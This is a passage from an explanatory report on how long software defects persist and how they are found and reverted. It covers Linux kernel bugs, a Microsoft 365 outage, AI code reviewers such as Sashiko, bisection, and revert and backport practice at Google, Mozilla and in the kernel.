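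Other patterns in the data are open to similar doubts. Defects lasted 0.88 years when the person who introduced them made the fix, compared with 2.59 years when someone else did. Qu concludes that long-term ownership of code helps. It may, but how long a defect lasts could also affect who fixes it, because a developer who leaves the project after three years cannot fix a defect that surfaces in the tenth.

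Defects from weekend commits lasted 45% longer than those from weekday commits, which Qu attributes partly to a shortage of reviewers at weekends. But the commits are dated by when developers wrote the changes, and review by email often happens days or weeks later, so many of these changes may have been reviewed on weekdays. Perhaps weekend contributors work more often on rarely used hardware, where defects take longer to notice.

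### A 19-year-old defect and a 20-minute test

The netfilter defect that lasted from August 2006 to August 2025 was rarely triggered and failed quietly. It was in the code that lists the network connections the kernel is tracking. When an entry does not fit into the current part of the list, the kernel saves its place and adds one to the entry's reference count, a tally of how many parts of the kernel still need it. The kernel frees the entry's memory when the count falls to zero. If the kernel stopped at the same entry twice in a row, the faulty code added one both times but later subtracted only one, so the count never reached zero and the memory was never freed.

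A program could list connections many times without meeting this condition, so p was low. Each failure wasted only a little memory and produced no error message, which kept q low too. The serious symptom came later, when the kernel tried to shut down an isolated network environment, such as those used to separate programs on a shared server. The kernel could then wait forever for the count to reach zero. This happened outside the code that lists connections, so an engineer who saw it had little reason to suspect that code.

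The developer who fixed the defect reported that running a particular stress test in a loop reproduced it in about 20 minutes. The defect had gone unnoticed for 19 years, about 500,000 times as long. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the people who missed it, since the 20 minutes do not include the time needed to think of the test or interpret the result. Still, the long delay in noticing the defect did not mean that it was hard to trigger on purpose.

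### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

A defect can also stay hidden in code that runs constantly. In July 2026, Microsoft installed a Windows fix on the gateway servers that handle connections to Exchange Online, its email service. The fix passed its load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble (Constantin, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, 2026). Under heavy load, however, it made processor cores compete for the same lock, which lets only one core use shared data at a time. The servers then ran out of memory and processing capacity.

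The problem was worse on newer servers, which have more cores. Microsoft had missed it because its load tests focused on weaker machines. The company usually tests older systems to see whether an update will overwhelm the weakest part of its network, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026).

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that together triggered the defect on 12 November. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the chat and video service Teams had shifted to the Exchange gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal and says it would not have disrupted service without the defect. As servers stopped responding, automatic systems moved their traffic to the remaining servers, which then failed too. Within two hours, more than 80%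 of the servers were unresponsive.

Microsoft's detection latency depends on when the clock starts:

- **From the July fix:** between 104 and 134 days, depending on the day in July.
- **From the shift of Teams traffic:** about 15 hours, during which scattered servers failed before Microsoft realised that it had a larger problem.
- **From the official start of the outage:** about ten minutes, going by the start time of 16:20 UTC in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

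Even these figures cover only the time until Microsoft recognised the outage, not until it identified the defect. Engineers needed about 15 more hours to start installing a repair. Rolling back recent updates had no effect because the faulty change was months old.

Microsoft said on 13 November that the outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents" (quoted in The Korea Times' *Microsoft 'deeply sorry' as outage triggers global chaos*, 2026). It made this statement before publishing either of its incident reports, and did not say in it whether AI tools helped write the July fix.

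The outage also did not fit the simple model, because the chance of failure was not constant. It was close to zero under ordinary load and then rose sharply on many servers at once, so engineers could learn little about the danger from months of normal operation. Suppose, for illustration, that maintenance and a shift of Teams traffic each affected one working day in ten, independently. Both would then coincide with the daily traffic peak about once in 100 working days, or every 20 weeks. Engineers who monitored the new fix closely for its first week would have had about a 5% chance of seeing it fail.

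## How much do AI reviewers and bug finders shorten detection?

AI tools can shorten detection by catching a defect before it is merged or by finding one that has been in the code for years. Google's Sashiko, which reviews Linux kernel changes, found about half of 1,000 recent bugs that human reviewers had missed. Other AI searches have uncovered flaws up to 27 years old in widely used software. The effect on the average defect lifetime is still unclear, because it depends on which defects the tools find and how quickly people can check and repair them.

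### How Sashiko reviews a kernel patch

Kernel developers email proposed changes, called patches, to public mailing lists. Gushchin (2026), in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, announced in March that Sashiko was reviewing every patch on the main list and several others, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model. The Linux Foundation's *Sashiko*, the project's documentation, lists eleven stages of review, which amount to the following steps:

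1. Sashiko applies the patch to a copy of the kernel and gives the model the change, related code and commits, and notes on the rules of that part of the kernel.
2. The model works out what the patch is for, looks for design mistakes and checks that the code matches its description.
3. It follows the order in which the instructions run, looking for faulty logic, missing checks and unhandled errors.
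4. Four specialised passes cover memory management, simultaneous operations, security and hardware.
5. The model merges duplicate concerns, compares them with concerns it has dismissed, and keeps those that hold up against the code.
6. It filters out false alarms once more, estimates how serious each remaining problem is and writes an ordinary review email.

Splitting the work into stages raised the discovery rate by almost 10%, Gushchin told other developers.

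### The test on 1,000 known bugs

Gushchin tested Sashiko on 1,000 recent kernel bugs, identified through "Fixes:" tags and otherwise unfiltered, and it found 53% of them. Human reviewers had missed every bug in this sample, so they necessarily score zero on it. The Linux Foundation considers Sashiko's result in some sense better than human performance for this reason, but the test leaves out the bugs that reviewers caught before the merge, some of which Sashiko might have missed.

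The result may overstate how well Sashiko does on new patches. Its developers raised the discovery rate from just over 30% to 53% in a couple of months, using better models, stages and instructions. If they tested each change on the same bugs, some of the gain may not carry over to new patches. The model may also have seen discussions of some of the bugs during training. The test counted only known bugs, so false alarms didn't lower the score.

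The 53% figure may also be too low. Gushchin points out that some bugs, such as performance problems and tricky build failures, are hard or impossible to spot by reading code. Sashiko's output also varies from run to run, so a second review of the same patch may find bugs the first missed.

The share of bugs a reviewer finds is a poor measure of the time it saves. The 100 invented defects in the previous section, 55 lasting 0.4 years on average and 45 lasting four years, spend a combined 202 years in the code. A reviewer that caught 53 of them would reduce that total by only 10% if all 53 were short-lived, but by 91% if they included all 45 long-lived ones. Gushchin's announcement doesn't break down the bugs found by age.

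A better test would compare parts of the kernel whose maintainers act on Sashiko's comments with similar parts whose maintainers ignore them, and count how many fixes the new code in each group later needs. Since 43% of the kernel defects in Qu's data took more than a year to fix, a reliable answer is unlikely before late 2027.

Results are lower on ReviewBench, GitHub's benchmark for AI code reviewers. In October 2026, the top-ranked tool found 26% of the confirmed problems, and 87.8% of what it reported was correct. These figures come from Foma (2026), an AI agent that queried the benchmark's data and published a note on them. Sashiko was tested on different code and different problems, so its higher result does not show that it is twice as good.

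### The dispute over false alarms

False alarms are harder to count than missed bugs. Based on limited manual checks, the Linux Foundation estimates that the false alarm rate is "well within 20% range" and describes most false alarms as a grey area.

Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory-management code, wanted to make Sashiko part of the approval process. In March 2026 he said he would not accept a set of patches until its authors had resolved or convincingly refuted every question in Sashiko's review. He also planned to wait for a new version whenever Sashiko could not apply the patches to its copy of the kernel. In *[PATCH v2 0/9] mm/huge_memory* (2026), an email thread, he suggested that authors post their patches, read the AI review after 24 hours and perhaps prepare a new version, then wait another 24 hours and repeat the cycle until the patches were ready to merge.

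Morton's evidence was a count of replies to his emails about Sashiko's comments. In 22 replies the authors agreed that their patches needed changes, and in 2 they said no changes were needed. Another 10 to 15 emails had no reply yet. He thought kernel developers could hardly ignore such a hit rate if they cared about not adding bugs.

Lorenzo Stoakes, who helps maintain the same code, objected in a reply on the mailing list (Stoakes, 2026). He included ten unanswered emails in the total, which reduced the hit rate to about 63%. He also pointed out that a review counted as a hit if at least one of its comments was right. In his experience, only about half of the individual comments were valid.

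Morton's count and Stoakes's estimate could both be right. If half of all comments are valid, a review with two comments has a 75% chance of containing at least one valid comment, and a review with three has an 88% chance. By Morton's count, reading a whole review is usually worthwhile, even if half of its comments are invalid, as Stoakes estimates. His 50% is harder to reconcile with the Linux Foundation's 20%. Both percentages depend on informal judgement, and people may disagree about whether a true but trivial remark is a false alarm.

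Stoakes worried mainly that Sashiko could keep generating work indefinitely for people who were already overstretched. Some comments were so complicated that only an expert could tell whether they mattered, and running the tool again could produce new ones. He also feared that newcomers would rewrite good patches to satisfy mistaken comments. He was already using the tool, and proposed that maintainers look only at the more serious warnings, and only when they could check them quickly. Gushchin agreed that nobody should have to answer every comment, but thought it reasonable to require answers to the serious ones.

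That compromise seems better than Morton's original rule. For the few maintainers who have to check the reports, one false alarm for each real bug is a small burden if the bug would otherwise have lasted for years, but a large one if the bug is a misleading comment in the code.

At LSFMM, a 2026 summit of kernel storage and memory developers, there was support for moving the instructions that Sashiko relies on into the kernel source tree. Participants did not settle what standard the instructions must meet or who would be responsible for them, according to Tabba (2026), in *Citation Needed*. Tabba, who wrote some of these instructions, explains that where they lack detail, the model's output is guesswork and sometimes includes hardware details that do not exist. Tabba argues that a false report of this kind is worse than a missed bug because a maintainer has to disprove it, which may be true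 if the missed bug is minor but is hardly true if it is a serious vulnerability.

Restricting the model to explicit rules can also reduce noise. *Learning From Developers* (2026) studied ten years of patch reviews in Linux's memory-management code and built a rule-based checker called FLINT. Its false-positive rate was 1.6 times lower, and it found two problems in a recent Linux version.

Sashiko has since become more widely accepted, though it is not an absolute requirement. Tso (2026) reported on the mailing list in May that the developers of ext4, a widely used Linux file system, had decided to accept its reviews. In July Morton accepted a set of patches from Stoakes even though Sashiko had been unable to apply them. The same month, in a debate that began with Sashiko, Torvalds said that Linux was not an anti-AI project (Ferreira, 2026, *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux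 kernel code review process*). DeVault (2026) objected in *AI in Linux* that contributors who do not want to use AI increasingly have to respond to it anyway.

### Finding defects that are already in the code

AI reviewers also find old defects while checking new changes. According to InfoQ, the AI reviewer on Anthropic's Claude Code team spends most of its effort on code that predates the change. Sashiko reports old defects less often. In *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), bexelbie, who works on Linux at Microsoft, sorted 466 of its comments on memory-management patches by matching phrases, without checking whether the comments were correct. About 9% concerned older problems, and these were concentrated in 19% of the reviews.

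Dedicated searches have found much more. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Many were ten or twenty years old, and the oldest, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old, according to Anthropic. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* lists a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. According to Anthropic's account in PC Gamer, every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed it. The thousand runs that led to the OpenBSD discovery cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

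Companies publicise their most striking finds, so these ages do not describe the typical defect. The discovery of a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system, has also drawn criticism. According to flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, MIT had fixed the same fault in its own copy of the code in 2007, and Mythos merely retrieved that fix from its training data. If so, the find is weak evidence that the model can detect unknown kinds of fault. It still helped FreeBSD's users, whose copy had stayed vulnerable until March 2026.

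Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that Mythos had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. Anthropic reports that 90.6% of these were real vulnerabilities, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. The roughly 17,000 findings with lower ratings may have a different error rate.

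Reading code can shorten detection most for defects that rarely cause failures, because a reader does not have to wait for the code to run. Suppose a yearly AI search finds half of the defects still present. The average time to detection would fall from four years to about one for defects that are slow to surface, but only from 0.4 years to about 0.3 for those that surface quickly. These figures assume that each search has an independent chance of finding each defect. If the model overlooks the same defects every year, most of the benefit comes from the first search.

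### Why discovery can outrun repair

By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, but only 97 of the findings (about 6%) had a confirmed patch, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 reported findings rated high or critical.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found it strange that almost none of the vulnerabilities had a patch and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. The lack of patches is partly explained by the project having begun only in April, so many reports were probably just a few weeks old. Patches may have followed later, and a count on a single date cannot show how long repairs usually take.

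Anthropic blames the shortage of people to check and report the findings and to design and distribute the patches. Some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly. If a tool finds 100 defects a month and maintainers can repair 20, 960 known defects will be waiting after a year. A tool twice as fast would add another 1,200 to the queue without increasing repairs. Detection latency would fall, but defects would wait longer for repair and stay in the code almost as long as before.

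Many AI-generated reports also need work before they count as detections, because they may be false, repeat known problems or give no working way to trigger the failure. *From Findings to Fixes* (Tan, October 2026) describes triaging more than 1,000 kernel bugs. Torvalds said in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt* that duplicates had overrun the kernel's security mailing list. LWN reported that the maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for bug reports in January 2026 because they received so many worthless ones.

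Gushchin planned to put the old defects found in Sashiko's reviews into a database for maintainers instead of sending them to patch authors. But Gushchin worried that many would then never be fixed, because a defect is more likely to be fixed if it is reported to someone already editing the code.

AI can also help with repairs. In November 2026 Torvalds credited AI fixes with most of the progress in the latest kernel, and BPF had more AI-written fixes than bug reports, which suggests that repair may be catching up in at least one part of the kernel (Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*). But someone still has to review the fixes, and that same month a memory-management reviewer gave up the role because of the large number of poor AI-written patches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*.

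### Proofs that exclude some faults

A machine-checked proof can rule out a whole class of faults before release. A person or AI states a property, such as "this program never reads memory outside its own data", in a formal language and writes a proof that it holds. A separate program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the proof's author. Such work used to be extremely slow. The proofs for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

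In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to repair bugs it had found, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. For one library, written for RISC-V chips, the proof shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, a range too large for ordinary tests to cover fully.

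The test programs are single-threaded (they do one thing at a time), so the proof does not cover the race conditions that last longest in the kernel. It also does not cover larger inputs or programs that use the library differently. The proof rules out only memory errors, so the invoicing company's function, which produced "31 April" without misusing memory, would have passed. To exclude that defect, someone would have had to state the correct rule for due dates, and a mistake in the rule would have made the proof worthless.

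### Do author and reviewer share blind spots?

An AI reviewer is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code. If a model misreads a requirement and writes code and tests that fit its misreading, a reviewer with similar training may read the requirement the same way and find nothing wrong. If two reviewers each catch half of all defects, a quarter of the defects get past both when their misses are unrelated, and half do when they miss exactly the same ones.

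Sashiko can find different bugs in the same patch on different runs, so some misses are clearly due to chance. Reviewing is also easier than writing code in some respects, because a reviewer starts from finished code and can look for one kind of fault at a time. Both points suggest that a model can catch some of its own mistakes, but they do not show how many.

We can't get that number from Sashiko's test because people wrote most of the code. DeVault counted just over 1,200 kernel commits between September 2025 and July 2026 that had a tag usually indicating AI help. By comparison, developers add more than 11,000 "Fixes:" tags in a typical year.

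To measure directly whether models overlook defects in their own code, researchers would need at least two models from different developers. Both models would write programs for the same tasks, and researchers would find the defects by running the programs, without relying on either model's judgement. Each model would then review both sets of programs. If each caught fewer defects in its own code than the other model did, after allowing for differences in overall skill, researchers would have evidence that a model has the same blind spot when writing and reviewing, and an estimate of its size.

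Without such a measurement, a team whose agents write and review most of its code cannot assume that a second AI review halves the remaining defects. Using a reviewer from another developer may help, but models trained on similar code could still share mistakes. Fuzzers, sanitizers and comparisons between old and new output are more independent checks because their results depend on what the program does when it runs.

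## How is a bad change found and reverted in a code repository?

Developers usually find a bad change by bisection, a search that halves the number of suspect changes with each test. They then revert the change or correct it with a new one. This can be quick if the test is reliable and the change is recent. It takes longer when the test gives inconsistent results or later code depends on the change. In the Linux kernel, even a finished fix can wait weeks for someone to merge it.

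### Finding the culprit by bisection

SZZ, the method researchers use to trace old defects, works backward from the fix, so it requires that a fix already exist. Bisection does not require a fix, only an earlier version that worked, a later one that does not, and a test that distinguishes them.

Suppose 1,000 changes separate the invoicing company's last good version from its current one. An engineer builds the version that includes the first 500 changes and creates an invoice dated 31 March. If the due date is wrong, the bad change is among those 500; otherwise, it is among the other 500. The next test splits the remaining changes in the same way. Halving 1,000 ten times leaves a single change, so ten tests are enough, and a million changes would need 20.

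Large projects need this search even when an existing test catches the defect, because it is impractical for them to run every test on every change. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, often combines from a handful to several dozen changes in one run of its performance tests, according to *Risk-Aware Batch Testing for Performance Regression Detection* (Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mierzwinski, 2026). When such a run reveals a slowdown, any change in the batch could have caused it.

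Bisection only works for regressions, since a feature that was faulty from the start has no good version to compare with. Engineers must also be able to reproduce the failure. In the Microsoft 365 outage, that would have meant recreating the heavy load on the newer servers. Bisection identifies the change that made the failure appear, but that change may only have exposed an older defect.

### What unreliable tests do to the search

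A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, for example because of a timing fault or an overloaded machine. This can ruin a bisection, because the search never returns to changes it has ruled out. Suppose change 700 of 1,000 is the bad one, but the test fails by chance on the version that ends with change 500. The search rules out changes 501 to 1,000, including the bad one. If all the remaining tests correctly pass, the search wrongly identifies change 500, which is harmless, as the bad change.

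If a test fails by accident in 10% of runs, a search through 1,000 changes has about a 40% chance of going wrong as a result. Rerunning each failed test, and accepting the failure only if it recurs, reduces the risk to about 5%. This assumes that the two runs are independent, but an overloaded machine could easily make both fail.

Google's solution is to weigh suspects instead of discarding them. Henderson, Dorward and colleagues (2023), in *Flake Aware Culprit Finding*, describe an algorithm that gives a probability to each suspect, and another to the possibility that there is no culprit at all. After every test, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Take three suspects and a test that fails by accident in a quarter of runs, with each of the four possibilities starting at 25%:

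- The test fails on the version that ends with change 2. If change 1 or 2 is the culprit, the test had to fail, but otherwise the failure was an accident. Changes 1 and 2 rise to 40% each, while change 3 and "no culprit" fall to 10% each.
- The test passes on the version that ends with change 1. This rules out change 1 and raises change 2 to 67%.
- The test fails again on the version that ends with change 2, which is now the culprit with a probability of 89%.

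Google's system assigns a higher starting probability to changes in files closely connected to the test, and it uses past results to estimate the chance of a false alarm.

Henderson and colleagues compared the new algorithm with ordinary bisection on 13,600 test failures at Google, about 40% of which had no culprit. When there was a culprit, ordinary bisection found it about 96.1% of the time and the new algorithm about 97.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from recognising failures that had no culprit. The comparison may favour the new algorithm, because the cases came from a production system that already used it.

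The algorithm also treats every passing test as proof that the code is free of the fault. That is a poor assumption for race conditions, where faulty code may pass most of the time and a single chance pass can wrongly rule out the change that caused the fault.

### What a revert does in Git

The command "git revert" creates a new commit that undoes an earlier one, deleting the lines it added and restoring the lines it deleted. The original commit stays in the history. The command "git reset" can also move a branch back to an earlier commit, but this rewrites history that colleagues may already have copied. Grape Up's *in case of a broken repository break glass* explains that a revert avoids this problem.

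To revert a bad commit, Git compares three versions of each affected file: the one just after the commit, the one just before it, and the current one. If nobody has since edited the lines that the commit changed, Git restores the old ones. If someone has, Git reports a conflict, and a person must decide which parts to keep.

At the invoicing company, later work could interfere with the revert in several ways:

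- A colleague edits the faulty line so that due dates skip public holidays. Git reports a conflict, because restoring the old line would remove the holiday rule.
- The agent's commit also added a "grace period" option to the function, and a new reminder feature uses it. The reminder code is in another file, so Git reports no conflict, but the program no longer builds or the reminders crash.
- A colleague notices that the due dates are a day late and subtracts a day in the reminder code. The revert goes through and the program builds, but some reminders now go out a day early.

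The last case is the most dangerous because neither Git nor the compiler warns about it. Only a test of the reminders or a customer report would reveal the new defect.

### When fixing forward is safer

The main advantage of a revert is that it restores code people have already used, while a fix is new code that may contain new defects. This advantage shrinks as the surrounding code changes. If developers revert a year-old change, they combine old code with a year of newer work, and nobody has run that combination.

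Fixing forward is usually safer when other code depends on the change, or when a revert would reopen a security hole. It can also make sense when an otherwise useful change has a small, obvious fault. A revert leaves the original task unfinished. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of research on changes that break other software, notes that automatic reverts restore a stable build but leave the underlying problem unsolved.

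Developers can also revert first and merge a corrected version later, which gives them time to work on the fix without pressure. According to the Linux kernel documentation, merging the corrected version should be straightforward because most of the code has already been reviewed.

### Do older changes become harder to revert?

Sayedsalehi and colleagues point out that a bad change is harder to undo when it is identified slowly, but they don't estimate how much harder. The difficulty probably grows with the delay, but there seem to be no published measurements of how quickly.

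A simple model gives some idea of what matters. Suppose that one in every 10,000 later changes edits the same lines as a given change or comes to depend on it. After n later changes, the chance that a clean revert is still possible is 0.9999ⁿ:

| Changes merged per day | After a week | After 30 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 94% | 48% |
| 160 | 89% | 62% | 0.3% |

In this model, a team that uses agents to increase its output eightfold also shortens its rollback window to an eighth. The real effect may be smaller, because agents that mostly write new features in separate files would interfere less with older changes.

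Users also adapt to changes, so fixing an old regression can cause a new one. In a 2023 statement that Leemhuis (2026, *docs*) collected for the kernel documentation, Torvalds said there is a time limit on fixing regressions. If people took a year or more to notice one, and fixing it could cause another, he may decide that everyone has to live with the new behaviour. Many kernel defects last longer than a year, so a simple revert may no longer be an option by the time someone notices them.

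### Automatic reverts at Google

Google tests changes before and after they enter its shared repository. When a test fails afterwards, the culprit finder described above searches for the change responsible. Reverting every change it flags would be fast but would also remove many harmless changes.

*SafeRevert* (Henderson, Kondareddy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the culprit finder was right for 99.54% of individual test failures, but only 77.37% of the changes it blamed were real culprits. The figures differ because one bad change often breaks many tests. Suppose 16 bad changes cause 1,000 test failures, and the culprit finder traces 995 of those failures correctly. If it blames five different harmless changes for the other five, it is right for 99.5% of failures, but only 16 of the 21 changes it blames (76%) are real culprits.

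At Google's scale, reverting every blamed change would have meant about 20 to 130 mistaken reverts a day. Developers whose changes were wrongly reverted would then have had to investigate failures in other teams' tests. Changes to core libraries are especially likely to be wrongly blamed because they affect so many tests. Some library developers had opted out of earlier automatic systems for this reason.

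Google had therefore relied on a simple rule, reverting a change only if at least ten failed tests pointed to it. SafeRevert replaces this rule with a machine-learning model that estimates whether the suspected change caused the failures. The model considers the number of failed tests, how flaky those tests have been, how many other changes were suspected, and features of the change itself. The system reverts the change only if the model's score exceeds a threshold chosen to keep mistaken reverts rare. The tests' history of flakiness was the most useful of these inputs.

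In a trial on about two weeks of past data, the two methods compared as follows:

| | Ten-test rule | SafeRevert |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real culprits reverted | 26.3% | 55.7% |
| Correct reverts | 860 | 1,823 |
| Share of reverts that were mistaken | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Mistaken reverts per day | 0.86 | 0.6 |

SafeRevert was better on every measure, but it still left 44% of the real culprits for people to handle. The production version was still being built at the time, and Henderson and colleagues warn that the trial may have used some information that would not be available when deciding whether to revert a change.

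The research itself had a defect that lasted through review. A programmer had typed ">" instead of ">=" in the verification system, which left some cases in a queue forever. As a result, about 15% of the data in the version sent to peer reviewers had no verified result. The team found the mistake only after the peer review and repeated the study.

"Safe" here means only that the change really broke the test, not that reverting it is harmless. SafeRevert would not detect a later change that compensated for the defect, as in the invoice reminder example. It also cannot act on defects that no test detects, which include many of the longest-lived ones.

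The threshold also reflects how much Google's developers dislike mistaken reverts. A looser threshold could have caught about 90% of real culprits, but it would also have reverted about 20% of the harmless changes under suspicion. That might be acceptable where agents write most of the code, since an agent can investigate a mistaken revert and resubmit the change with little human effort. However, each resubmission uses more testing capacity, which is already scarce at companies with many agents.

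### Backouts at Mozilla

At Mozilla, staff known as sheriffs decide whether to revert a change, rather than the person who wrote it. Approved changes to Firefox first enter a repository called autoland, where automated tests run. The sheriffs watch the results and merge successful changes into the main repository, mozilla-central, according to *Decoding the Issue Resolution Process in Practice via Issue Report Analysis* (2025). If a change causes failures, a sheriff reverts it, which Mozilla calls a backout.

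The sheriffs first decide whether a failure is a regression or a flaky result, as Mozilla's *Sheriffed intermittent failures* describes. For regressions, Mozilla's *Sheriffing/How To/Backouts* gives the following procedure:

1. Close the repository so that nobody can add changes during the backout.
2. Identify the faulty change and create a commit that undoes it, with the reason in the description.
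3. Add the commit to the repository.
4. Send the author the error log and a request for a response, because developers receive so many automatic messages that they might miss an ordinary comment.

If the sheriffs are unsure whether a backout will solve the problem, they can try it on a separate test server first.

Mozilla's *Sheriffing and Backouts* (2017) explains that sheriffs backed out faulty changes on autoland immediately. Elsewhere, they tried to contact the developer and accepted a quick repair if possible, but backed out the change if they got no answer within about five minutes. This wait began only after the tests had run and a sheriff had identified the faulty change.

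Mozilla routinely backs out changes. Tomcat (2017), one of the sheriffs, counted 297 backouts and about 2,900 pushes in one month, or roughly one backout for every ten pushes. This ratio is not the share of changes that were faulty, because a push can contain several changes. It also doesn't measure how often defects reached Firefox users, because many backouts happen before a change enters the main repository. A project that tests changes before merging them would record far fewer reverts for code of the same quality, so its revert rate is hard to compare with Mozilla's.

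Slowdowns take longer to handle than failed tests because measurements vary from run to run. After an alert, sheriffs check whether the slowdown is real and test the individual changes in the batch. In one case, Mozilla gave the developer of a suspected change three business days to respond before a possible backout. Under Mozilla's *Performance Regressions Policy*, if a slowdown affects one of a few critical tests, sheriffs back out the change as soon as they confirm it as the cause.

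Sayedsalehi and colleagues examined whether Mozilla could find bad changes sooner by testing risky changes first and in smaller batches. They trained a model to estimate each change's risk from its description and code, then simulated the approach on past Firefox changes. The best method needed 32.4% fewer test runs than a simulation of Mozilla's current practice. It also cut the longest time to find a bad change by 26.2%, while the average time stayed about the same.

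The risk estimates were only moderately accurate. Given one harmful and one harmless change, the best model ranked the harmful one as riskier about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure is uncertain because the model's final test included only 15 harmful changes.

### The Linux kernel's regression rules

The kernel's "no regressions" rule is strict in principle, but its success depends on many maintainers, who each look after one part of the kernel. Kernel developers have no sheriffs who undo a bad change within minutes.

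For Torvalds, a regression is a change that breaks something real users do, even if they relied on a bug or on undocumented behaviour. Besides the deadlines for severe and mild cases mentioned in the first section, the Linux kernel documentation has one for regressions in recent releases:

| Type of regression | Target |
|---|---|
| Severe, or affecting many users | Two or three days |
| Present in a recent release | By the Sunday after next |
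| Other | Within three weeks, or slightly longer if the problem is easy to live with |

Developers should put this work ahead of almost everything else and always consider a revert, which is often the quickest and least dangerous solution.

In January 2026, Torvalds wrote that a user's complaint should basically lead to an immediate fix, possibly a "revert and rethink". A few days later he explained that "immediate" generally meant within a week if the change that caused the problem was known. He thought developers were sometimes too attached to their changes and saw a revert as too drastic. In his view, reverting also protects maintainers from the stress of an unresolved report that people keep asking about.

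Apart from regressions that people notice only after years, he allows very few exceptions. The main one is a serious security problem that can't be fixed while keeping the old behaviour.

Kernel developers often questioned or ignored the existing guidance, so Leemhuis, who tracks kernel regressions as a volunteer, added more of Torvalds's statements to the documentation.

Leemhuis, in *regressions*, a set of slides from 2024, shows where the time goes. In the best case, a user reports a regression on the Tuesday after the first release candidate, a test version that Torvalds publishes before the final release. A developer posts a fix on Wednesday, another reviews it by Thursday, and Torvalds includes it in the second release candidate that weekend. New candidates usually appear every week, so small delays add up:

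- If the review takes until Monday, the fix misses the second candidate and appears in the third.
- If the maintainer then waits until Friday to accept the fix, it appears in the fourth.
- If the maintainer keeps it for another two and a half weeks before sending it to Torvalds, it appears in the sixth.

The fix is the same in each case, but users of the test versions receive it about four weeks later. Leemhuis notes that writing a fix is usually not the problem. Some teams have too few people, some see no urgency, and some maintainers dislike sending Torvalds a request with only one fix. In another example, developers spend five weeks looking for a fix before agreeing to a revert that would have worked from the start.

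In the worst example, the fix for a regression in a finished release waits nine weeks for the next development cycle. It never reaches the older releases because it lacks the tag that requests a backport. These examples illustrate the delays but do not show how common each one is. Leemhuis acknowledges that developers fix many regressions within one to three weeks, while others take three months.

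### How long kernel regressions take to fix

Ruohonen and Alami (2024), in *Fast Fixes and Faulty Drivers*, measured how long it took to fix 936 Linux kernel regressions from 2021 to 2024 that were tracked by the program regzbot. The time from the first report to the last fixing commit averaged 25 days, with a median of 12 days. An earlier study, which used the kernel's bug tracker, had found an average of about 109 days. Part of the difference may come from the choice of cases, since regzbot tracks regressions that someone has taken the trouble to register.

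About 60% of the fixes had a tag showing that another developer had reviewed or tested them, and these fixes took about as long overall as the others. The size of the change also explained little of the variation in time, while the part of the kernel explained more. Ruohonen and Alami considered twelve factors, and even a model with all of them explained only a modest part of the variation. This fits Leemhuis's account that much depends on how particular maintainers work, although they did not measure maintainers' habits directly.

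Ruohonen and Alami looked at reviews of the fixes, not of the changes that caused the problems, so their finding does not show that code review is useless against regressions. Developers may also review difficult fixes more carefully, which could hide any time that review saves.

The study included only regressions that developers had already resolved. If many of the unresolved ones were old, the true average would be higher than 25 days. The results also don't measure how often developers meet the official targets, because the targets count time from when someone identifies the culprit, while the study counts from the first report.

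Most importantly, the 25 days exclude the time before that report. Regzbot does not search for the commit that caused a regression, so Ruohonen and Alami could not calculate how long each regression had been in the code. If a regression went unnoticed for five years and was fixed ten days after the report, it would count as ten days, the same as if a user had reported it on the day it appeared.

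## How do backports carry fixes, and new faults, into older releases?

Most Linux users run a kernel that is months or years behind the main line of development, so a fix reaches them only after someone backports it. The wait can be less than a week or more than a year. Backports also introduce regressions, usually because the older code lacks something the fix depends on. In a 2020 count, roughly 2% to 12% of the changes in the kernel's stable series caused a regression, depending on the series and the method of counting.

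### Why most users run older kernels

Every mainline version of the kernel adds features as well as fixes, and new features bring new defects. Most distributions, such as Ubuntu and Debian, therefore choose one version, keep it for years and mainly add fixes. They usually build on a long-term support (LTS) series, which kernel developers may maintain for up to six years.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Investigation of Patch Porting Practices of the Linux Kernel Ecosystem*, compared the strategies of eight distributions. Arch and Fedora move to a new major version every two or three months. Almost all fixes reached them within 100 days of entering the mainline, but so did every new mainline defect. The LTS series took in only 3% to 13% of the defects that entered the mainline during their lifetimes. SUSE's enterprise kernels, which copy the most fixes individually, took in 14% to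 18%. No distribution did best on speed, completeness and stability at once.

### The route of a fix

A fix normally passes through six stages on its way to users:

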